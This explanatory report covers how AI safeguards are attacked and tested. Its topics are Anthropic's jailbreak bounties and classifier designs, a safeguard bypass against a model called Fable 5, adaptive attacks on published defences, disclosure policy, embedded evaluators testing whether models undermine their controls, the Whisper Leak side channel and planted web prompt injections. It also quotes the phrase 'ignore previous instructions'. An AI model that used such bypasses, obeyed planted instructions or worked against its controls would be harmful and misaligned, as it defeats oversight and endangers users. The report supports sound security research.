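Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a further bounty of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues later reported on four systems, the first of which used two classifiers on that model. Its main weakness was that the output classifier evaluated answers without the question, and some harmful answers look harmless on their own. The researchers replaced both classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that evaluates the question and answer together.

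This worked better but cost half as much again, so they added a cheap first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the main classifier. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to Claude's own internal activity. It adds almost nothing to the cost because Claude has already done the computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system combines their two scores:

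z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that drew out answers at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attack queries | Serious flaws | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
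| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The large fall in cost is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because the last system faced the fewest queries and the counts of flaws are small. If it had been as weak as the two-stage system, testers would still have found at most one flaw about 48% of the time, assuming that every query had the same chance of success. If it had been as weak as the first system, this would have happened about 12% of the time.

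The bounty participants found four universal jailbreaks in the first system, one in the second and none in the last two. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Fable 5 and the price of caution

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with exceptional hacking skills, and extended the classifiers to cover cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry. When the classifiers detect a forbidden request, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions. Some of the requests that triggered the switch were plainly harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?"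 triggered it at first but soon stopped doing so.

SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* summarises the tests before the launch. A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. It produced no universal jailbreak and two narrow ones, both for simpler tasks. Within a few hours, the UK government's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. In about two days it extended the method to multi-step tasks, but it did not complete a long attack. The institute warned that its testing time did not measure how strong the safeguards were compared with others.

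Three days after the launch, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 because researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same code. This suggests that the researchers gained little from the bypass. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless programming requests more often. Access returned on 1 July.

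In another dispute that month over the same question, Kovacs reports in the trade publication SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined a researcher's examples of supposed jailbreaks and dismissed them. The company said that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such judgements, which is a good reason for a severity scale that other companies and governments can apply.

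The restrictions have since loosened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

### What an unbroken record can show

Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is

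P(none) = e^(−λT)

The final system in the 2026 paper withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. If testers could break it once every 580 hours on average, they would still have had about a 5% chance of finding nothing in that time. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the system is not much easier to break than that, but 580 hours is only about a week's work for fifteen people.

The real rate is unlikely to be steady, because people learn as they go and a few are much better than the rest. If Anthropic had ended its public round after five days, it could have reported that nobody had passed all eight questions.

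The kind of attack used to test a defence matters as much as the hours spent testing it. Many developers use a fixed collection of old jailbreaks, which can show that a defence stops those jailbreaks but not whether it would stop an attack designed specifically for it. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and adapted their attacks to each one, using search programs, machine learning and a competition with more than 500 people. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. Two of the defences let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but more than 95% of the adapted ones.

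These researchers deliberately gave themselves ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take, so their result does not mean that an ordinary user could do the same. It does mean that the 4.4% from Anthropic's prepared prompts is weaker evidence than the public round, in which people could see what failed and try something else. Sharma and colleagues saw a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks in the fact that no single technique in the prepared set got answers to all ten questions, but a participant in the public round found a universal jailbreak within a week.

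### Prize-seekers and determined attackers

Prizes and rules influence who takes part and what they try. The private round paid for answers with half the detail of the unguarded model's, so participants had little reason to seek fuller ones. Cunningham and colleagues later raised the top prize to $35,000, added a bonus for more detailed answers and paid less for attacks that worked on only a few questions. This encouraged participants to look for universal jailbreaks but gave them less reason to report narrow ones that might suit a real attacker. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement, which may put off researchers who want to publish their methods.

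A volunteer with a deadline is therefore a poor stand-in for a determined attacker, who can work for months, needs no permission and has reason to keep a successful method secret. Experts broke the two-stage system after the bounty participants had failed, which is good evidence for this objection. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* also reported an automated attack that succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers, using 660,000 queries at a cost of $330.

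In other ways the volunteers had it easier than a real attacker. A grader told them whether an answer was good enough, while someone making a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Government testers get even more help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave them the classifiers' scores and, at critical times, daily contact with its staff. When these testers succeed, they show that a flaw exists, but an outsider might need much longer to find it.

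Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the public round. On its ordinary service, it could investigate anyone who repeatedly triggered them and fix a weakness once it was known. The company accepts that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. SC Media quotes Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks calling such protections "speed bumps rather than barricades", which is close to Anthropic's own description. Whether they slow an attacker enough depends on how quickly the company notices the attack, which a trial with fixed classifiers doesn't measure. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

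## Why researchers attack systems and publish the results

Anthropic invited people to attack its classifiers and paid those who succeeded. Many other researchers attack chatbots without an invitation and publish what they find. Nicholas Carlini worked on several of the studies of memorised text and stolen parameters. In *Why I attack* (2024), he says he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys puzzles. He also thinks the work matters, because nobody can fix a flaw they don't know about. Researchers give several other reasons, some more convincing than others.

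### What an attack can achieve

The most familiar reason is to find a flaw before somebody uses it to do harm. In July 2025 a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two software flaws that the team at first thought were useless to attackers. But the team combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the whole chain worked about half the time. A reviewer who looked only at the software might have dismissed both flaws. An attacker could have used the chain to control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

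The strength of this reason depends on how likely someone else was to find the same flaw. For chatbots, that seems likely. Another team published the attack on OpenAI's final layer a week after Carlini's team did, and people were already extracting encrypted reasoning when researchers described the method.

Attacks also measure something that ordinary tests miss. If F(x) is the probability that a system fails on prompt x, an ordinary test estimates the average

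E_{x∼D}[F(x)]

where D is the mix of prompts that the testers expect. An attacker cares about the worst case,

max_{x∈A} F(x)

where A is every prompt the attacker could send. Suppose that a system always fails on one prompt in a billion and never on the rest. A test with 10,000 random prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of including a bad one, but an attacker who finds a bad one can use it every time. ChatGPT's memorised text stayed hidden from ordinary tests in much this way. An attack gives only a lower bound, however. If the best attack found works 40% of the time, the worst case is at least 40%, and nobody knows how much higher it is.

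Outsiders can use attacks to check what a company says about its product. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's containers could not make direct requests to the internet, but Check Point got data out of one through domain-name lookups. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) supports outside assessment as a way to validate safety claims and guard against blind spots. A single successful attack can disprove a claim that something is impossible, but testing a claim that it is rare requires a representative sample, which most attack studies don't provide.

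Researchers' attacks have only sometimes led to fixes. The theft of model layers and the cache audit led companies to change their services, but the platforms whose applications leaked their system prompts had reported no fixes by publication. Companies seem to act fastest when they can remove a feature or separate customers from one another, and much more slowly when they would have to change what a model has learned.

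Carlini also thinks that trying to break a system is the best way to learn how it works, because the attacker has to understand something that the builder overlooked. The repeated-word attack led researchers to examine how models treat the token that separates training documents, though they never fully explained the effect. Researchers learn less from an automated search. One such search produced the gibberish that made Mistral's assistant send out personal details, but readers can't tell from the string why it worked.

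Finally, publication informs people who can't fix the flaw but can protect themselves from it. Carlini and his colleagues showed that for under $100, an attacker could buy expired web domains that had hosted images in public training sets, put new images there, and corrupt any model trained on those sets. They warned the owners of the datasets, who added checks to detect changed files. They still published the attack because other people would build datasets with the same weakness. Regulators and courts also use such findings, as in the copyright cases over memorised books.

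### A system that stays safe when its design is known

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a rule for military ciphers, now called Kerckhoffs's principle: a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, has to stay hidden. Enemies can learn a cipher's design from captured equipment, former employees or patient study, and replacing the design takes years.

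The appliance shop violates this principle if it loses money as soon as a customer reads its system prompt. Having a separate program enforce the €40 limit would satisfy the principle, since a customer who knows exactly how that program works still can't get more than €40. Anthropic followed the principle in its private trial by telling participants how the classifiers worked.

Publishing a design also lets strangers test it. Nobody has proved that AES, the standard cipher for most encrypted data, is secure. The US government chose it in 2000 after a competition in which cryptographers spent years trying to break one another's entries. People have kept trying to break AES since, and it is trusted because they have failed. The designers' own failure to break it would be weak evidence, because they would tend to miss the same flaws in testing that they missed in designing it. Carlini applies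 this reasoning to machine learning. He thinks anyone who publishes a defence should expect other people to try to break it.

However, failed attacks are weaker evidence of security for a chatbot than for a cipher. Some encryption methods come with a proof that anyone who broke them could also solve a specific mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers. The problem's difficulty is an assumption, but a precise one that mathematicians have tested for decades. Nobody has found a comparable problem that an attacker must solve to jailbreak a model.

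A cipher also has a safety margin that its users can calculate. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Adding one bit to the key doubles that time. Nobody can make a similar calculation for a chatbot's settings. A larger model or a stricter classifier may be harder to fool, but researchers can find out how much harder only by running more attacks.

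AI companies replace their models every few months, and each new version needs testing again. The AES cipher, by contrast, has not changed since the US government adopted it, so every year of failed attacks adds to the evidence that it is secure. Cryptographers also agree on what it means to break a cipher, whereas Anthropic had to invent a marking scheme to decide whether its participants had broken Claude's safeguards.

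These limits apply to the model's learned behaviour, but not to every part of the service around it. For example, a cache that mixes a secret salt into its codes relies on a cryptographic hash function, so the comparison with a cipher works well there.

### Objections to publishing

Publishing an attack can help attackers, so Carlini thinks the decision to publish should depend on whether anyone can fix the flaw. If the maker can, he says researchers should give it time to do so. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he found a flaw in the university's enrolment system that could have let him withdraw any student who opened a web page he controlled. The people who had built the system were gone and students had to use it, so he kept the flaw to himself for four years.

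If nobody can fix a flaw, Carlini favours publishing it at once, because delay lets more people rely on something broken. His example is Glaze, a tool from the University of Chicago that makes small changes to artists' images so that AI models trained on them will perform badly. An artist can't update an image that somebody has already downloaded, and that person can keep it until an attack on Glaze appears. Carlini and his colleagues therefore sent the developers a draft to check for errors but did not wait for a new version of Glaze. Carlini says Ben Zhao, whose group made Glaze, has accused him of not caring about improving security.

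Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* allows the non-profit laboratory, which tests AI models, to withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, such as instructions for making dangerous materials. Transluce is especially cautious about models that anyone can download, because their developers can't patch the downloaded copies.

The two positions differ more over who can act on the news of a flaw than over whether the flaw can be fixed. An artist who learns that Glaze doesn't work can stop relying on it, but the possible victims of a chemical weapon gain nothing from reading the jailbreak that helped somebody make one. Carlini's own silence about the enrolment system is consistent with this distinction, since the students couldn't have protected themselves. Researchers can often warn people without helping attackers by describing the kind of flaw and its severity but withholding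 the text of the working attack.

Another objection is that academic publishing rewards novelty more than usefulness. A new attack is easier to publish than a report that an old one still works, although the report may matter more to an operator. For example, a plain request for a French translation still worked on many models in the NEVAN audit. Carlini admits that he chooses puzzles he enjoys, and argues that people work better on problems that interest them. That is probably true, but it leaves the dull problems to somebody else. Bounties can help because the sponsor decides what to pay for.

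Critics can also point out that attacks far outnumber lasting fixes. Carlini accepts that attacking may be easier than defending, and says he has co-written more attacks on one family of defences than everyone else in the field combined. He also helped break most of the 12 published defences tested in 2025. These results are discouraging, but a company that relied on one of the broken defences would have been no safer if it hadn't known about the flaw. Most of the fixes that have lasted removed something, such as a shared software store or the combination of two API settings. Research that identifies which kinds of defence last is useful even when it finds more failures.

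Tests on live services may also involve real people's data. Careful researchers avoid this by playing both attacker and victim, as in the cache studies. Others couldn't, or chose not to. The repeated-word attack produced real phone numbers and email addresses, and the team that decoded encrypted reasoning found strangers' passwords in published logs. That team could have proved its method on its own logs, but then nobody would have known that users had exposed real secrets. Researchers have to weigh the benefit against the intrusion each time. Transluce's policy allows it to redact personal information before publication, which hides the information from readers, but the researchers still see it.

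### Deadlines and bugs

Responsible disclosure means telling a system's maker about a flaw privately and allowing time for a fix, customarily about 90 days, before publishing. Without a deadline, the maker could delay the fix forever.

That period is getting shorter for ordinary software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets new deadlines for flaws that the company finds in other people's products and reports on or after 1 January 2027. Makers will get 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest. If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit stays at seven days. Anthropic argues that AI has undermined the assumptions behind the old period, which were that people wrote fixes slowly and that nobody else would soon find the same flaw.

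The longer a flaw stays unfixed, the more likely someone else is to discover it. If other people find flaws at a steady rate and take 90 days on average to find a particular one, the chance that somebody else finds it is 28% within 30 days and 63% within 90 days. A 30-day deadline reduces this risk only if the maker can meet it. Otherwise, publishing exposes an unfixed flaw to every attacker, so Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for systems that are hard to update.

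Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters, will shorten its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. The team will apply the same limit to minor and serious flaws because, it argues, severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find them. OpenAI, by contrast, expects its models to find more complex flaws, which may take longer to fix properly, though it keeps the right to publish when that serves the public interest.

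None of these deadlines was written for flaws in a model's behaviour. A programmer can often correct a line of code in a month, but a developer who retrains a model in that time may only teach it to refuse the wording used in the report.

Companies disagree about whether it is a bug when a chatbot reveals hidden information. Alibaba and Baidu paid bounties for leaked system prompts, while OpenAI considers bounty programmes a poor fit for most problems with a model's behaviour. OpenAI directs reports of AI safety problems to different channels from reports of ordinary security flaws, and asks people who report a security flaw not to publicise it while the company fixes it. How a company classifies a problem can determine who reads the report, whether the finder gets paid and whether a deadline applies.

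Transluce treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious people could soon use it to do real harm, and a specific fix exists. Universal jailbreaks and the most dangerous failures of safeguards count. Transluce generally publishes vulnerabilities in publicly available systems within 60 days of telling the developer. It classes most other problems, such as flattery, manipulation and hate speech, as behavioural flaws and decides each case separately. It may publish without warning the developer if the developer has no feasible fix, or if people could use the information to choose a safer product.

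By this test, a cache that reveals other customers' prompts is plainly a security vulnerability. A model that recites its system prompt is harder to classify because nobody has a complete fix. Extracting memorised text meets the test only in part, because OpenAI could block the repeated-word request but could not easily remove the text from the model.

### Legal protection for researchers

A tester often has to do what a company's terms forbid, such as asking a model for dangerous instructions. The company may suspend the tester's account or sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that fear of these consequences discourages useful research. They asked AI companies to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from lawsuits if they acted in good faith and followed disclosure rules, and a technical one, which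 would protect their accounts from suspension. Some companies had programmes that gave researchers access, but the companies chose who took part, which left room for favouritism.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared way to pass reports to every affected company. When the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, one developer's private fix does little for the others. The non-disclosure agreement in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, for example, may keep a finding from competitors whose models have the same weakness.

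Companies have partly met these requests. Several had already promised not to sue over good-faith security research, and OpenAI extended its promise to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. Evaluators also have some leverage. Transluce may refuse to give advance warning to a developer that offers no safe harbour or has a record of retaliating against researchers.

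American law gives narrower protection. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to use the main anti-hacking law to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It covers tests for security flaws, so a study of bias or memorised novels might fall outside it. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI testers from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It found that the obstacles testers described came mostly from companies' control over access to their models, which an exemption would not have changed.

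### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders who can only chat with a model can't see how a company trains it or how the company uses unreleased models. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies, with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The company would rather have outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

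Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October, with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table gives the terms of three arrangements.

| Evaluator and company | People and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
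| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; anything learned from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including their full reasoning, and selected safety tests | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |

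Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR is allowed to publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs approval to publish.

Some of this work resembles the attacks in the earlier cases. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes tests of whether models try to undermine their own controls. One claim Apollo will examine is OpenAI's statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that strong red teaming does not make models do this. Apollo can test that claim only by trying hard to get models to undermine their controls.

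Critics say OpenAI's version falls short of the promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the assessments, for which no standards exist yet. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual assessors and chooses which employees they meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms Transluce published confirm that OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff.

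Another difficulty is that there is no settled way to pay for independent work, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot beyond computing, equipment and workspace. By contrast, Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, according to the same document.

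In a separate review in November, METR examined about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the company's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up AI development.

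The public therefore learned something important that no outside attack on Claude could have revealed, but it can't verify part of it. An attack through the public chat window reveals much less about the company, but anyone with an account can try to repeat it, and the researchers don't need the company's approval to publish.

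## How research attackers differ from real ones

Researchers choose what kind of attacker to imagine, and critics complain that they imagine attackers who don't exist. This complaint predates today's chatbots. It began with research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, such as a picture of a stop sign with its pixels slightly altered so that a program mistakes it for something else.

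Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that more than fifty papers on defences against such inputs used much the same rules. The attacker receives a picture x, which the model correctly labels y, and may add a change δ no larger than a limit ε. The attacker looks for the change that most increases the model's error L:

δ* = argmax L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

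Many of the papers allow attackers to make only changes so small that a person would hardly notice them. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to obey such a limit and found no convincing example. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with it. Somebody who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down without knowing anything about machine learning.

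Attackers of chatbots can usually type whatever they like, so the objection to tiny changes hardly applies to them. But Gilmer and colleagues also asked whether somebody with the same goal would choose an easier method, which is a fair question about chatbots too. In one test, PLeak's computed strings recovered far more system prompts than handwritten queries did. Yet queries that enthusiasts had posted online extracted prompts from 89% of 1,200 applications, so an attacker who can copy one of these queries has little reason to run a search program.

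### Counting queries and counting hours

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for real cases of the attackers that researchers describe. Gradients are the calculations that PLeak and many attacks on image classifiers use to choose the next change to try. The team found no incident involving them in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harm caused by AI systems. A security company then gave the team data from its detector of phishing sites, which are fake pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The team examined a few of the others more closely and found tricks that were decades old.

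The researchers also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences. Three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. Most attack papers counted queries instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team used 608 and was the first. If a query cost one cent and an hour of work cost $50, the 288 extra queries would cost $2.88, the same as about three and a half minutes of work.

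Other papers make the same criticism. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks and finds that academics carried out some of them without malice, and that it is unclear who else would want to. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the criticism to attacks on network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't normally query.

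Defenders of the research argue that an attack shows what is possible, and that a company needs to plan before there is a first victim. Gilmer and colleagues accept that researchers should consider future threats, but they want a realistic example for each set of rules. Defenders also argue that the method in a paper can stand in for a cruder one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best, without using gradients. But cruder methods may also do worse in practice than in papers. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on image classifiers were less effective against real cloud services than published success rates of over 95% suggested.

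The reply that has gained the most strength since 2022 is that attacks become easier over time. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* reports that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the hacking abilities of leading models were doubling about every four months by April 2026, compared with every eight months earlier. That is about an eightfold increase over a year, up from nearly threefold. AI agents can also supply the skill and patience that Apruzzese and colleagues said researchers had left out when measuring what an attack requires. If an agent does the work, the 288 extra queries matter more than the hours.

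### Chats exposed without an attack

Many users' chats have reached strangers without anyone attacking a model. In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see titles from other people's chat histories. The cause was a bug in redis-py, a free program that ChatGPT used to fetch account data from a cache. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in a shared connection and could go to another user. OpenAI said the bug might also have revealed payment details, including the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

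In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. That summer, ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results. Users had created links to share them and ticked a box that let search engines find them, though some had probably misunderstood the option. OpenAI removed it. Forbes then reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok, whose share button had put them on public pages.

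A less visible kind of exposure comes from trackers, small programs that website owners add to measure visits and advertising. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chatbot websites in May 2026. They created accounts, sent the same prompts to comparable sites, moved between conversations and recorded everything that left the browser. They also used a modified browser that logs everything each program on a page does, so they could see what a tracker had read before it sent anything.

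A tracker on a shop's website may collect the page title, which shows that a visitor looked at running shoes. Many chatbot websites give each conversation its own page and write its title from the user's prompt, so the same tracker collects a summary of what the user asked. This often happens when the user reopens an old conversation, because the site reports a new page view. You.com put the whole prompt in the page's address, and each time the researchers submitted a prompt, Google received an average of 92 requests containing it. On two other sites, Microsoft's Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay visits, collected the prompt directly from the input box.

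| Result | General chatbots | Education, health and legal chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 25 | 17 |
| Sent conversation titles to trackers | 13 | 8 |
| Sent the exact prompt as well | 4 | 5 |
| Sent titles, and also the user's email address | 11 | 8 |
| Sent the conversation and the email address to the same company | 8 | 7 |

21 chatbots sent titles and nine sent exact prompts. Both totals count one service, iAsk, twice, because the researchers tested its study aid and its companion mode separately. One leaked prompt was about anxiety and trouble sleeping. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent Meta and ByteDance the conversation title and the user's email address in a single request.

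The audit shows what the tracking companies received but not whether they read it or linked it to anyone. The researchers accepted all cookies and tested from one place in the eastern United States, so results may differ for users who refuse cookies or live elsewhere. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) describes a similar problem, with 15 of 20 popular chatbots sharing the addresses or identifiers of conversations with outside companies.

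This exposure is fairly easy to stop, unlike a model's tendency to follow planted instructions. ChatGPT and Grok had been sending conversation titles, but both removed the trackers during the study. TheLawGPT changed its tracker's settings after Bekos and colleagues wrote to it. Users can block the trackers in their browsers, and a chatbot could give its conversations vaguer titles.

### Eavesdropping on encrypted answers

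A network operator can learn something about a chat even if the website has no trackers. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes an attack by someone who can watch a user's encrypted traffic but can't read it, such as an internet provider, a government agency or another customer on a café's Wi-Fi. The attacker tries to learn whether the user is asking about a particular subject.

Most chatbots send an answer in pieces as the model writes it. The usual encryption hides the text of each piece but not its length:

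size of encrypted piece = size of original piece + C

C is a constant, so a piece containing "laundering" is nine bytes longer than one containing "a". The pattern of piece sizes and the gaps between pieces depends partly on the subject of the answer.

McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to 28 models, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the money-laundering conversations from sizes and timings, and tested them on versions of the question held back from training. They scored each classifier by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 100% if it finds every target conversation and raises no false alarms. The best classifier scored more than 97% on 17 of the 28 models.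 Its lowest score was 71.2%, on one of Amazon's Nova models.

A real watcher would see very few conversations about money laundering among a great many others. If there are N other conversations for each target, the share of alarms that are correct is

precision = r / (r + N f)

where r is the share of target conversations that the classifier finds and f is the share of other conversations that it flags by mistake. With N at 10,000, the researchers projected a precision of 100% for 17 models if the watcher was content to find 20% of the targets.

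That projection is fragile. For GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service, precision was 100% when the classifier found 5% of the targets but only 2.3% when it found 10%. By the formula, 2.3% corresponds to one false alarm in about 2,350 unrelated questions, so 100% seems to mean that a test of roughly that size produced no false alarms. The true rate could still be as high as one in 780, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a watcher who found 20% of the targets would get about 64 false alarms for each correct alarm. McDonald and Bar Or also warn that their projections go well beyond the test data.

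A state could reduce false alarms by watching the same people for longer. If errors were independent, someone who had two conversations about other subjects would be wrongly flagged both times in about one case out of 600,000, while someone who asked about the target subject twice would be flagged both times in one case out of 25. The researchers tested only single questions on one subject, and longer conversations might reveal more. But ordinary traffic is messier than traffic from a test machine, and the watcher has to train a new classifier for each subject.

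The researchers tested three fixes, all on versions of GPT-4o mini, which was especially hard to protect.

| Fix | Score before | Score after | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Timing still gives something away |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | The answer appears in larger steps |
| Insert fake pieces at random | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

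Sending five tokens at a time worked much better on most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tried. OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random text after the pair reported the problem, and they think this probably removes the practical risk for now. Sending pieces of constant size at a constant rate would protect users better, but it would slow the answers down and use more bandwidth.

Despite its limits, Whisper Leak suits some real attackers. Internet providers and states already carry or monitor chatbot traffic, and they can train the classifier by asking a chatbot about 22,000 questions from an ordinary account. By contrast, an attacker who wants to read prompts from a shared cache must reach the right server and send many guesses before the cached prompt expires.

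### Instructions planted on the web

Indirect prompt injection is easier to measure than eavesdropping because the attacker has to leave text where a model will read it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found another 3,300 instructions using two search engines for internet-connected machines.

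Few of these instructions appear to be attempts at theft. Website operators wrote 81% of those in the main collection, often to deter or detect AI programs that copy their pages. Another 18% were in material such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in users' comments. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. About 1,500 instructions were meant to improve somebody's reputation, for example by getting the model to treat a page as the only reliable source on its subject.

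The attacks seldom worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, small models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

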